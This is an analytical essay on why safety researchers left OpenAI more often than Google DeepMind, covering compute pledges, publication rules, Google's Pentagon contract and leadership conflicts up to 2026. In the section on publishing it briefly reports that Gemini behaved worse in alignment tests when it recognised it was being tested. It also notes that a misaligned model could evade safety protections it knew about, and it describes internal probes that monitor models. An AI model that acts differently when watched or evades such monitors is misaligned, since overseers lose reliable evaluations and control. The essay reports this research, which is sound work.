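OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the profit cap and gave investors ordinary shares, so they had more to gain from growth than before. Microsoft received about 27% of the new public benefit corporation and the OpenAI Foundation 26%, although the foundation kept the power to appoint the board. OpenAI also kept its formal duty to the mission, agreeing with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

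This history supports the idea that a need for capital pushes a laboratory towards products. But money was probably not the only motive. OpenAI's leaders also argued that releasing systems step by step was the safest way to learn about the systems' faults. Robinson objected to this practice when he resigned in 2026.

### Whether commercial pressure drives safety staff out

Leike and Kokotajlo both linked the departures from OpenAI to its emphasis on products, and Amodei's group left expecting to do less product development.

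DeepMind's experience after 2022 is harder to reconcile with the argument. The merger pushed it towards products, and its safety team began working closely with the people who build Gemini. If commercial pressure were enough to drive safety researchers out, many should have left in 2023 and 2024. Instead the team nearly doubled, and most of the debate group was still there in April 2025.

Anthropic fits this explanation even less well. It has no rich parent company, has raised large sums from investors, and sells a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. Yet in SignalFire's figures, it retained staff slightly better than DeepMind and much better than OpenAI. Those figures cover all employees, but some safety researchers also chose to join the company, including Leike and Schulman, who both came from OpenAI.

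These staff left OpenAI for another company that also depended on investors and products, so dependence on capital cannot have been their whole objection. They may have minded how OpenAI's leaders weighed safety against other goals, or how much support safety work received. A company's funding affects both but does not fully determine them.

### Why the stronger safeguard did not help

OpenAI kept fewer of its safety researchers than DeepMind did, although on paper it protected them better. OpenAI's board could put the mission ahead of profit, while Alphabet's directors answer to shareholders. If formal structure determined who stayed, OpenAI should have kept more people.

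Part of the explanation is that a board cannot always use its legal power. OpenAI's nonprofit directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they had no substitute for Microsoft's computing power or the staff who trained the models. They dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. DeepMind's leaders had no comparable legal power, but they seldom needed it until the early 2020s because Google was content to pay for research.

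A safeguard of this kind also protects the mission rather than the people who work on it. A board meets occasionally to consider large decisions. It doesn't set a researcher's workload or intervene when a team loses an argument over computing time, so a safety researcher could have fully trusted the directors' intentions and still found the job impossible.

A strong promise may even make resignations more likely. People who join a company because it has promised to put safety first have a reason to leave when they stop believing it, while those who join a subsidiary of an advertising company may expect less. This is speculative, because no one has directly measured what recruits expected at either company. But Turner's resignation is consistent with it. He took DeepMind's ethical commitments seriously and left when he concluded that Google had broken them.

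### DeepMind's separation weakens

Studying DeepMind over 2025 and 2026 is a better test than comparing the two companies, because DeepMind's position changed while much of its safety staff stayed the same. If separation from Google had helped to keep them, some of them should have left after DeepMind lost it, and they should have mentioned the change when they left.

| Date | Change at Google or DeepMind | Known departures of safety researchers |
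|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | None |
| June 2025 | Kavukcuoglu starts reporting directly to Pichai | None |
| April 2026 | Google signs a classified contract with the Pentagon | None |
| May 2026 | London staff ask Google to recognise two unions | None |
| June 2026 | | Turner leaves |
| August 2026 | Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive | Engels leaves |
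| September 2026 | The responsibility team moves out of DeepMind | Chughtai announces his resignation |

Google had made its weapons pledge in its 2018 AI Principles, after staff protested against Project Maven, an earlier defence contract. The company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing new principles without either prohibition. He said in a later interview that the principles had not changed. Turner pointed out the contradiction on an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed, but he stayed for another 16 months.

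The Pentagon contract put the change of policy into practice. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it allowed the US Department of Defense to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Turner had drafted a 25-page alternative with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which military-law experts had praised. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. More junior staff gave it a first review, but Turner never heard back from the senior staff. He learned from a group chat that Google had signed. DeepMind's leaders told employees at an internal meeting that Google had a robust process for checking such contracts against its principles.

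The episode showed how little control DeepMind's staff had over what Google did with their models. It is weaker evidence that a different structure would have led to a different decision, because OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit and had no parent company, signed a similar deal. Turner believed that OpenAI's contract was somewhat more restrictive than Google's, though he noted that some analysts had found wide loopholes in it. Of the leading AI companies, only Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government punished it by labeling it a supply-chain risk.

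In May some of DeepMind's London staff tried to gain the leverage that the 2014 terms had failed to give them. They asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as their joint representatives, partly to block military use of their technology by the United States and Israel, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026). Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, and told Nolan that it would negotiate in good faith. The union drive is a sign of serious discontent, which may lead staff to leave, but people who organise a union usually intend to stay.

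### A new chief and a smaller DeepMind

The change of leadership in August 2026 was less sudden than it looked. Kavukcuoglu had reported directly to Pichai since June 2025, when Google made him its chief AI architect (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Three engineers thought Google was absorbing the lab and shifting power from London to California. The symbolism of DeepMind having no chief executive of its own was hard to miss, but one of the three called it only a "small step" in a longer trend.

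Google disputed this account. A spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. Hassabis wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

Both versions could be partly true. Kavukcuoglu had already moved to California, as had Sebastian Borgeaud, who led an important AI coding project, so the people running Gemini were now mostly in one place. The three engineers were anonymous and may not have been typical, and none is known to have worked on safety.

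Competition gave Google an obvious motive to push DeepMind to move faster. Google's most powerful new model was months late, and Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had urged hundreds of DeepMind employees in April to speed up. *The messy politics behind Google’s big AI shakeup* mentions Hassabis's preference for long-term research over shipping products quickly. Google was now applying the kind of pressure that a rich parent company was supposed to spare its laboratory.

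Later that month, news broke that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that staff had warned the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down.

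Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them shape safety across its products. Two years earlier, in *Building for our AI future*, it had given almost the opposite reason for a move in the other direction, saying that responsible AI teams were moving into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both arrangements may have advantages, but a team that looks for dangers in new models needs to see those models early, and Google's earlier reasoning supports the staff on that point.

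ASAT was a separate group, and the reports of the transfer do not mention it. Its members could still have drawn conclusions from watching Google move 90 colleagues who also tested models for severe risks.

### The reasons people gave in 2026

Of DeepMind's three public resignations, Turner's fits the structural explanation best. He described DeepMind as a failed experiment in corporate governance and traced the failure from the 2014 sale to the Pentagon contract. He concluded that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws, because well-meaning people inside a company do not reliably stand firm.

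The timing only partly supports him. Turner left on 9 June, two months before Hassabis gave up his post, so the leadership change cannot have caused Turner's resignation. The decision to drop the weapons pledge did not make him leave either. He resigned over one contract, and would presumably have resigned from an independent DeepMind too if its leaders had made the same choice.

Engels left less than three weeks after the leadership change, but his stated reasons, like Chughtai's, concerned the dangers of AI development across the whole industry. Neither is known to have blamed Google's control over DeepMind.

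People at other companies were giving similar warnings at about the same time. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and Robinson from OpenAI by early October. DeepMind was a subsidiary, OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit, and Anthropic had been founded by former OpenAI staff with safety as its purpose. Alarm about the technology explains resignations at all three much more easily than anything specific to DeepMind's ownership does. But because people at all three shared that alarm, it can't explain why OpenAI lost so many more of its safety staff in earlier years.

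Public statements may omit some reasons for leaving. Someone who already feared the pace of AI development might have tolerated it longer in a laboratory that felt independent, without mentioning this in a resignation post. A few months is also a short time to judge the effects of a reorganisation. Krakovna was still at DeepMind in November, three months after Hassabis stepped back. If the loss of separation does make long-serving researchers like her more likely to leave, the effect may take another year or two to show.

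## Research freedom and resources as an explanation

Researchers mostly feel the effects of ownership in their daily work, through whether they can choose their own problems, get enough computing power and colleagues, publish, and see their results used. These conditions can conflict. Researchers who study abstract questions with pen and paper hardly need permission, but the company may ignore their answers. Work on the company's main model can change how it responds to millions of users, but it requires competing for chips and persuading other teams.

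If research freedom explains the gap in retention, DeepMind's safety researchers should have had more of it than OpenAI's during the years when they stayed longer. They should also have started to leave once they had less.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

Large models run on huge numbers of specialised chips, and safety researchers compete with product teams for them. OpenAI seemed to settle that competition in advance when it announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023.

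OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of the promise of computing power. The first follows the introduction of the new team and says that the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The second, further down, spreads the 20% over four years and assigns it to the whole problem of aligning superhuman AI. Leike and Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, called the team OpenAI's chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

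Leike sounded pleased in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023): "20% of compute is not a small amount".

The wording left open who would get the computing power and when. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never gave it a clear way to calculate the share. The person described three possible schedules. To compare them, suppose that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year:

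| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The team lasted only ten months. If it had received computing power at a rate of 4 units a year, it would have been far behind the first schedule, slightly behind the second and ahead of the third.

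OpenAI also promised a share of the computing power it had already secured, which is much less than the same share of everything it would later buy. If its computing power had doubled every year from 100 units, a fixed 20 units would have shrunk from 20% of the total to 2.5% after three years (20 ÷ 800). This limit is easy to miss in the South China Morning Post's description of the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which can be read as including future purchases.

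### What the Superalignment team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when requests were refused, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

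The team still produced some research, including the weak-to-strong paper in December 2023. One of the sources said the shortage delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Their agreement is good evidence that managers refused the requests, but it doesn't show that the refusals were unreasonable. That depends on who else needed the chips. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

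Leike made the same complaint under his own name after resigning in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", so that important research was getting harder to do.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and agreeing that safety work had to keep up with each new model. The approach they described relied much more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. The dispute was therefore partly about which safety problems should get the chips. A manager who cared about safety but favored testing current models could have refused the team's requests.

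That summer, in Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise of 20% for "research on AI safety", a broader description than the original. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would do so over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman then posted that the company had committed at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company", adding "as we said last july", according to NDTV.

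Altman was partly right, because OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it reserved the computing power for aligning superhuman AI, and said the Superalignment team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If all safety work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of the target with product testing it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the target under either reading without figures for how much computing power each team used.

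This shortage of resources fits the 2024 departures well. The team's leader complained about it when he left, and several colleagues confirmed his account. The shortage does little to explain the departures of 2020 and 2021, because Amodei ran OpenAI's research and his group is very unlikely to have left for lack of access to chips.

### DeepMind's work on small models

Safety researchers at DeepMind spent years on questions that needed little computing power. Krakovna's early test environments were tiny compared with a language model, and Everitt's work on incentives was largely mathematics.

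Members of DeepMind's Alignment Team had "quite a lot of freedom" compared with most of the company, according to a hiring notice that DeepMind's two safety teams published before the 2023 merger. To start a project, they only had to convince a manager and find enough willing colleagues. The notice described the team as a collection of people with very different views of the problem, who would not normally work together.

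Some of their projects were purely conceptual. One examined what happens when AI becomes so sophisticated that people can judge only the outcomes of its work, not the reasoning behind it. Others compared ways of dividing the alignment problem into parts, or assessed arguments about how hard it is. The experiments included a study of grokking, in which a neural network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. Many of the engineering jobs involved smaller models, though a few projects used DeepMind's largest ones.

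This approach let the team try ideas quickly but gave it less useful feedback from reality, as acknowledged in the notice. Years can pass without anyone finding out whether a conceptual argument applies to a real system.

Irving's Scalable Alignment Team was more like OpenAI's, because it relied on large language models and worked closely with the people who trained them. If dependence on large models were enough to drive safety researchers away, this team should have had the most trouble keeping them. Irving did leave, but he did not blame a shortage of computing power.

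DeepMind made no public promise comparable to OpenAI's 20%, so its researchers had no such target to hold it to. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Shah pointed out that DeepMind had funded an AGI safety team since well before he joined, although it didn't have to. As the team's leader, he has an interest in defending his employer, but the long record of funding supports his point.

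Shah also told Wiblin that he distrusts firm commitments by AI companies, because the best approach keeps changing. Two or three years earlier, people had wanted to train models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. Many researchers would now remove that material from the training data, partly so that a model doesn't learn how to play a malicious AI. A promise to include it would now look like a mistake. His objection applies less to a promise of computing power, since a team that changes its methods can still use the same chips.

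### Freedom to publish

Brundage resigned from OpenAI partly because of limits on what he could publish. He accepted that a company may reasonably restrict what its researchers publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. But he had not always agreed with the company's position, and The Obsolete Newsletter quoted him as saying that, for him, "the constraints have become too much". The newsletter concluded that OpenAI was policing his work too harshly, a stronger charge than he made himself.

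Brundage worked on policy, where a paper can easily contradict what the company is telling governments. Technical researchers may have found it easier to publish. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it said it planned to share the results widely, and the team did publish. Leike's public complaints were about computing power and priorities. According to Korbak, his dismissal in 2026 involved a related freedom, the freedom to talk to an outside evaluator.

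At DeepMind, the best-documented complaint came from Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool AI systems or extract private data from them. He joined Google Brain in 2018 and came to DeepMind through the merger, but was not on its safety team. In *Career Update* (March 2025), Carlini wrote that he was leaving for Anthropic because DeepMind's leaders no longer supported his kind of research. He wrote that getting papers approved had become much harder over several years, and that he had been able to publish only by pushing his work through regardless of the rules.

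He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, because no single company can find and fix them all, and that scientific papers should be free of both publicity and lawyers' hedging. He thought the leadership shared neither principle. He did not blame his colleagues or immediate managers, whom he praised. Before accepting Anthropic's offer, he spent more than 20 hours talking to its staff and became fairly confident that it supported publishing safety research. He admitted that another recruit might not get the assurances he had received.

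About a month later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. It cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan writes that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and that papers became harder to publish if they revealed commercially valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to protect its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere.

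Safety researchers look for weaknesses in AI products, so these rules could have affected them badly. Yet ASAT continued to publish unflattering results, including a finding that Gemini sometimes behaved worse in alignment tests when it recognised that it was being tested, apparently because it interpreted the tests as measuring its strategic ability. The team also published studies of how Gemini acquires its safety properties in training. Shah and Farquhar count more than 70 pieces of outside research that the team advised on in the two years to July 2026.

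The team's unpublished work is harder to judge. It includes the team's recent debate experiments and most of its work on protections against severe risks. Commercial secrecy may be one reason, but safety researchers can also have their own reasons not to publish. Shah told Wiblin that a misaligned model could evade protections more easily if it knew about them in great detail.

### From conceptual research to Gemini

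ASAT's turn towards Gemini also changed which problems it chose. It had preferred conceptual approaches that might work even for superhuman AI. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar described the field as in the "midgame", and the team concentrated more on the systems Google runs in production.

They give three reasons for the change. Today's models probably resemble the future systems that will speed up AI research, so progress on aligning current models should carry over. Early choices may also persist. For instance, models now reason in readable language, and developers could lose that advantage through training. Finally, AI could soon begin to drive its own development, in which case the next few versions of Gemini are the ones that need to be aligned.

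These scientific reasons suggest that the team changed direction because its leaders changed their minds. But Google also wanted more attention to Gemini at the time, for commercial reasons, and two team leaders writing in public would be unlikely to dwell on pressure from their superiors. The change was also incomplete, since the team kept its research on debate and its theoretical work on agents' goals and beliefs.

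Shah told Wiblin that the bottleneck in the team's work on Gemini is now implementation, because the team has plenty of ideas and knows what to do. Google has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and that one model has to follow instructions, answer quickly, speak many languages and behave safely. Shah guessed at about 100 such requirements. A change that improves safety may unexpectedly make the model worse at meeting several others, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters that run outside the model are easier to adjust, but they can't solve every problem.

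He therefore advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He thinks they care about safety, but everybody is busy, and a proposal succeeds when it explains exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else. One of the team's successes was getting probes into production. These are small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and installing them meant changing many parts of the system that runs Gemini.

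In 2022 a researcher on the Alignment Team had to persuade only a manager and a few collaborators, but a researcher who wants to change Gemini has to satisfy the people responsible for everything else the model does. In return, the work reaches a product that a great many people use instead of staying in a small test environment.

Shah said that over the previous year or two the team had also needed to hire more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", and relatively fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. That meant more software engineering, although research judgement still mattered. DeepMind was hiring fewer safety staff than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time.

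### Whether the narrowing cost DeepMind safety staff

DeepMind's safety researchers thus had less freedom to choose their topics by 2026, and probably less freedom to publish. None of the people known to have left the team gave either change as a reason.

Turner said the most about his reasons for leaving. His essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* is mainly about the military contract, and he doesn't complain in it about paper approval or having to work on Gemini. Neither Engels nor Chughtai is known to have mentioned publication rules. Carlini, who was not on the team, is the only one of these researchers who clearly left over publication.

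The narrowing may have mattered more elsewhere in DeepMind. A former engineer told Nolan that people hired before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and suddenly had to build products for Google. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold2 authors to other projects, some connected with Gemini, within a year. Tom Hurd, who founded the data company Zeki, noted that DeepMind got worse at attracting and keeping researchers at about the time it tightened its publication rules.

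That coincidence is weak evidence. Zeki measured the fall in DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures from 2023, two years before the new rules became public. The merger and the rush to catch up with ChatGPT happened in between. When Nolan asked three current and two former employees about the recent departures, they mentioned rivals' offers of cash and shares, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and low morale.

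The safety team might have kept its staff despite the narrowing for two other reasons. Its members could see their methods in use, which may have made up for some of the lost freedom. And because the team now looks for people who like implementation, researchers who want complete freedom may never apply. In that case, the downside of the narrowing would be in who joins the team, which retention figures don't measure.

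### Closeness to the main models

OpenAI's safety researchers may have left in larger numbers because they had more influence to lose. The company's chief scientist helped lead the Superalignment team, and the team's research competed for chips with OpenAI's next product. A DeepMind researcher doing theoretical work on incentives had far fewer reasons for conflict.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. The known refusals concerned computing power, which matters most to people who work with large models. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, law professor Salib (2024) wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for safety researchers because it had the most capable systems to study. Salib reasoned that people who sincerely feared AI would leave only if the company had clearly stopped supporting their work. That is too strong, since they might also leave because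 of a personal conflict or a better offer. But the argument explains why access to the best models might not keep a researcher whose requests the company keeps refusing.

Other evidence counts against it. After the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI moved its remaining researchers into its main research organisation, which should have brought them closer to the models. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw possible merit in this arrangement, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority. Several of the researchers left over the next three months anyway. Closeness to the models attracted Carlini, who chose Anthropic over a nonprofit or a university largely because he wanted to influence the design of large models before their release.

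Closeness by itself therefore doesn't seem to make people leave. It makes them depend more on other teams' decisions and senior managers' support, and at OpenAI that support failed. DeepMind's earlier researchers depended on it less, which probably made their jobs more stable but less influential.

ASAT's move towards Gemini now tests this explanation. Its members need product teams' cooperation much more than they did in 2022, so they have more to fight over. If working closely with product teams causes conflict, some members should eventually leave over refused requests or blocked changes, as Leike did. None had publicly given such a reason by late 2026. Shah still recommends jobs like theirs because he thinks company safety teams probably have the most influence on the technical work actually done to make AI systems safe. A researcher who agrees with him can accept writing fewer papers,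 provided that Google keeps adopting the team's work.

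## Leadership conflict as an explanation

Safety staff may have left OpenAI mainly because of who ran it. The company's two largest losses of safety staff came after the leaders of those groups fell out with Sam Altman, the chief executive, or Greg Brockman, the president. DeepMind's safety team had no comparable break with the company's leaders. Even when a dispute starts because a manager refuses a request for computing power, the quarrel may do more damage than the shortage.

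Leaders may disagree over strategy, such as whether to release a model now or test it for another six months. They may also compete over who gets to decide, or one may stop believing what the other says. Evidence or a compromise can settle a disagreement over strategy, and a new reporting line can settle a contest for authority. Lost trust is harder to repair, because any compromise depends on promises that one leader no longer believes.

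The people involved also have reasons to prefer one description to another. Someone who resigns would rather mention safety than ambition, and a company would rather call its critics ambitious than admit they had a point.

### The quarrel between 2016 and 2020

Outsiders knew little about the 2020 split for years, partly because OpenAI and the group that left had agreed not to disparage each other. Kevin Roose reported this in The Atlantic in September 2026, and 龙 summarised his article in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. The agreement helps explain why OpenAI's announcement of Dario Amodei's departure was so friendly.

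Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a book and obtained internal emails and chat logs, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). Keach Hagey, who wrote the 2025 Altman biography *The Optimist*, had published another reconstruction with Berber Jin in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, which To Vima republished. Both accounts rely heavily on unnamed people's memories of old arguments, and many of those people have a stake in one of two competing companies.

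Hagey and Jin trace the tension to early 2016, at a group house in San Francisco, before Amodei joined OpenAI. Brockman argued that AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei preferred to go to the government first with sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, to list what each employee had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel.

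That autumn OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money from governments in return for rights to future AGI. The countries they considered included the United States, China and Russia, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026). Hagey and Jin trace the idea to a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired. The adviser wanted OpenAI to help companies and governments coordinate, and Brockman saw this as a way to raise funds. In Roose's version, Brockman and Sutskever planned an auction because they expected governments to take control of AGI eventually anyway.

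Amodei wrote to them in December 2017 that the plan could worsen an arms race and lead to human rights atrocities. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The disagreement over strategy was serious and concerned safety, but OpenAI dropped the idea and Amodei stayed for another three years.

The events of 2018 look more like a loss of trust. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. The promises don't strictly contradict each other, since people can have the power to fire a chief executive without running the company, but Amodei could still reasonably feel that Altman had misled him.

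Much of the conflict that followed was over authority. Brockman wanted to work on the language models that Amodei's sister Daniela was developing with Alec Radford, and she offered to step down from leading the project if he joined. Altman reluctantly kept Brockman off the project. In November 2019 Altman promoted Amodei to vice president of research and promised him as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei in turn agreed not to denigrate projects he didn't believe in.

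A few months later, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard this from another executive, so Daniela called her into the room, and the executive said she had no idea what he meant. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. She answered him point by point, and Brockman at one stage offered to withdraw his review.

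### Microsoft, commerce, safety and control

An early explanation for the split was Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a press report in which two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the deal. In a November 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said it was false that his group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because they opposed commercialisation. He said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 and that his concern was how OpenAI went about commercialisation.

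The two explanations are easier to reconcile if the argument was over Altman's honesty about the deal. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Amodei wanted to make sure that Microsoft couldn't veto a sale of OpenAI to such a project, but Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei believed that Altman had either conceded the point to get the deal done or never raised it, and had then lied about it, as 龙 relates from Roose's reporting.

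Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* supports this reading. In its chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), she writes that Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about the deal and to his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. But Amodei's denial is convenient for him. By 2025 Anthropic had raised $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, so he would look inconsistent if he had left OpenAI over a $1 billion investment.

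Amodei wanted less emphasis on products. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a memo contrasting market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful things, with public-good companies, which work on AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Altman argued that only a for-profit could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

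They also argued over who could use the models. While OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers, and later said he had found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. That dispute was partly about safety, but also about whether colleagues were telling each other the truth. In 2020 Altman suggested giving early access to the rapper Kanye West, whose behaviour was erratic at the time, but Jack Clark, the policy director, stopped it.

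Hao gives safety the most weight. She writes that Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's executives fundamentally disagreed about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group had believed that larger models would keep getting better and that they would need safety work as well as scale. One colleague told Roose that Amodei would cut arguments short by declaring his choice morally right, which infuriated teams that did not work on safety. Clark told Big Technology that the group spent half its time trying to persuade other people and the other half working.

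Other OpenAI staff saw the group's concern for safety as a way to take control of the company. An OpenAI spokesperson came close to this view, telling Big Technology that AI should benefit everyone, "not just those who say it's too risky for anyone but themselves". The spokesperson added that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, funding and model releases had since become standard practice, including at Anthropic. This is a good argument against strategy as the main cause, because Anthropic also builds very large models, sells access to them and takes money from technology companies.

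The terms on which Amodei would have stayed at OpenAI are better evidence of what he wanted than later explanations, but accounts of those terms differ. One account is in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records Sutskever's sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025.

| Source | What Amodei reportedly wanted |
|---|---|
| Hagey and Jin | To report directly to the board, and not to work with Brockman |
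| Roose, via 龙 | A veto for the safety team over product releases, among other terms |
| Sutskever's deposition | To run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired |

Each of these demands would have moved power from Altman or Brockman to Amodei and his allies, but that doesn't prove he mainly wanted power. Someone who no longer believes a chief executive's promises will naturally ask for formal authority, and a veto over releases is also a safety measure. Some of the quarrels, however, had little to do with safety. For example, Amodei was angry when Brockman and Altman arranged a meeting with Barack Obama without telling him.

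The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure* reports that Amodei attributed his exit to lost trust in the leaders' sincerity, not to technical disagreements. He told Big Technology that a company's leaders must be honest and sincere, or the people working for them are "just contributing to something bad". He is hardly a neutral source. Business Today (2026) reported that he told an interviewer in June 2026 that he was at peace with each company going its own way, but a few months earlier he had called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to his staff.

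Sutskever's account is more useful because he disagreed with Amodei about who should run research. He thought Amodei's conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. He and Amodei therefore made much the same complaint about Altman. Lost trust seems to have mattered most in 2020. The two sides distrusted each other over Microsoft, product releases and safety, and Amodei proposed greater authority as the remedy.

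### The attempt to dismiss Altman

Three years later, Sutskever tried to remove Altman. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

The board's independent directors asked Sutskever to set out his concerns, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

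Sutskever's doubts about OpenAI's chief executive began in late 2022 or earlier, well before the company announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, already wanted the chief executive gone when the team began. A shortage of computing power on the team therefore can't have caused his distrust, though it may have deepened it.

Sutskever's evidence had weaknesses. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and he did not check her claims with the other people involved. She claimed, for example, that Altman had told her the company's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go through OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever never asked Jason Kwon, whose opinion Altman was supposedly reporting, about this. In 2025 he said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

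Murati had firsthand knowledge. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in a video deposition heard in court in May 2026, she said Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip the safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. This is probably the episode in the memo. Trust is hard to separate from safety here because a safety review is worth little if executives can't rely on what they are told about it.

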